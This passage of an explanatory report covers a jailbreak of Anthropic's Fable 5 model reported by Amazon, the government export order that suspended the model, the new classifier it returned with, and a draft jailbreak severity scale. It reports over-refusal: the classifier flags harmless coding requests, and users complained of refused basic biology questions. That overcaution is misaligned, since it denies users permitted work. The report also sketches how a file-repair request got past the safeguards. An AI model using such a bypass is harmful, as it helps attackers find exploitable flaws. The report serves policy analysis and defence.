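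Accounts also differ on how the government learned of the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy mentioned it during a call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a Politico report that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Either way, the government heard about the jailbreak no more than two days after launch, so Anthropic had little time to fix it first.

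### The order of 12 June

At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

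The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a real choice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). The source close to Anthropic said the company received the deadline without details of the threat.

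Even with full details, 90 minutes would not have been long enough to retrain a classifier and check how many harmless requests it blocked. If both accounts are accurate, the only demand Anthropic could have met in time was to withdraw the model. Amodei declined because he considered the bypass too narrow to justify withdrawing it.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The government had reasons to worry. Anthropic had said that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and Amazon, which had close ties to Anthropic, was now reporting a way round them. Axios reported that at least five other companies had called officials. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), the government had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had proof.

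Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Nolan's summary of that reporting goes further and describes a suspicion that such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Neither account came with public evidence, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks. If the concern was about access to Mythos, a new classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it.

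Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, which listed several other models that could review code in the same way. Most signatories had not read Amazon's paper.

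These comparisons show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not whether the technique would have worked on harder ones. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, which a weak model may find as readily as a strong one. The government's worry makes more sense if the same request would also have gotten Fable 5 to find obscure flaws that no other public model could. Applying the technique to code with flaws like these would test this, but none of the public accounts describes such a test.

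Anthropic's own rules depend on the same distinction. Anthropic says the safeguards are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing much of defenders' routine work. A request to repair a file looks the same whether the file's flaw is simple or obscure, so a classifier that judges only the request would have trouble telling the two apart. It might do better if it also checked what the model finds.

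Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, who need AI systems to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic did choose her as a reviewer, and she believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

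### Eighteen days to lift the order

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June to meet officials. The talks ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore access and include a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

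On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had made "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier.

The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and the model returned a day later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* rounds the length of the ban down, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* overcounts by a day, giving 19 days between the order and 30 June.

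| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first public claim | 9 June | About 10 June (Pliny, disputed) | About 1 day |
| Launch to the government's order | 9 June | 12 June | 3 days |
| Government's call to suspension | 12 June, 1 p.m. | 12 June, about 10 p.m. | 9 hours |
| Amazon's report to suspension | 9 to 12 June | 12 June | At most 3 days |
| Order to end of controls | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
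| Order to return | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Amazon's report to return with the new classifier | 9 to 12 June | 1 July | 19 to 22 days |

Two rows could count as the time to patch. Amazon's technique stopped working on 12 June for the public, who lost access to the model that day, so strictly by the definition the interval was at most three days. But people usually mean a repair that leaves the product running, and users did not get one until 1 July.

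The second figure includes time for negotiation, so neither figure measures how fast Anthropic can repair a jailbreak. Anthropic says that it "moved quickly" but doesn't say when the classifier was ready. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it by 30 June, so training and testing took at most 21 days, counting from the earliest possible date of Amazon's report, and perhaps much less.

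At least part of the wait was about matters other than fixing the jailbreak. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says these include early access for government testers to new models and their safeguards, faster sharing of information about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. None of these was necessary to block Amazon's technique. The partial approval of 26 June also covered Mythos 5, although the new classifier was for Fable 5.

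The public record is compatible with the classifier being ready on 22 June or on 29 June. If it was ready on the earlier date, the repair took 10 days from the order and the government's decision took another 8; if it was ready on the later date, the repair took 17 days and the decision took one more. Anthropic had little reason to finish the classifier before the talks ended, because it couldn't release Fable 5 until the government agreed.

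### What the new classifier does

Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company doesn't say how many attempts it made or whether it included reworded requests, so the figure supports only the claim that this technique now rarely works.

The block may do little to improve security if Anthropic is right about the other models. The system sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so someone who tries Amazon's technique may get much the same help from the older model. The block matters more for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

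Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the department that issued the order, praised both the old and the new safeguards. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so praise for the old ones doesn't contradict the order, but it suggests that the government's own testers saw no general failure. Anthropic's account is the only public source for the center's verdict, and it includes no figures.

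Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gives no rate. Users had already found the model too strict in its first few days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained of further limits on coding tasks and of refusals to answer basic biology questions. The biology refusals probably have another cause, because the new classifier targets cybersecurity. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms in the following weeks.

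Moussouris's prediction was partly right. A fix was possible in the sense that Anthropic could block the technique, but the fix also hindered defenders, as she had said it would. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody outside the company can judge whether the tradeoff was reasonable.

Anthropic expected people to find many more minor jailbreaks, and some narrow harmful ones, after Fable 5 returned. On 24 July, Pliny claimed to have a technique for every model, which would include Fable 5, but he is withholding it. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 that month and found no universal jailbreak.

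### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the dispute was about whether a real bypass was serious enough to justify pulling a product, and the industry had no agreed way to judge that. Shortly after the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates each technique on four axes.

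| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work | Output that other available tools or models can already produce |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | Many kinds of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | One prompt, on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
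| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were four times more serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one. Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example if the technique produced one exceptionally dangerous result or the developer had no quick way to block it.

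Unlike on the other axes, a score of zero on capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. A jailbreak used to find Log4Shell would therefore have counted as severe in December 2021 but rates zero today.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would also rate CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. It would have scored above zero on breadth, because it worked on several flaws, and high on discoverability once the press had described it, but neither score would change the rating. The government would presumably dispute the score of zero for capability gain. A shared scale makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree, but settling the disagreement would still require a test on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

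Because a jailbreak is rated against existing tools, its rating can also fall without a fix if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is a fair measure of what attackers gain from one more jailbreak, but it makes each developer's ratings depend partly on how careful the others are.

The Frontier Model Forum has also released a framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. A common scale would be most useful if governments accepted it too, because a government acted on the Fable 5 report.

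Anthropic says it will use the severity ratings to decide how quickly to respond. For the most serious jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It sets no deadline for completing a fix, and it could confirm the severity well after a report arrives. The promise would not have applied to Amazon's report, which Anthropic considered minor.
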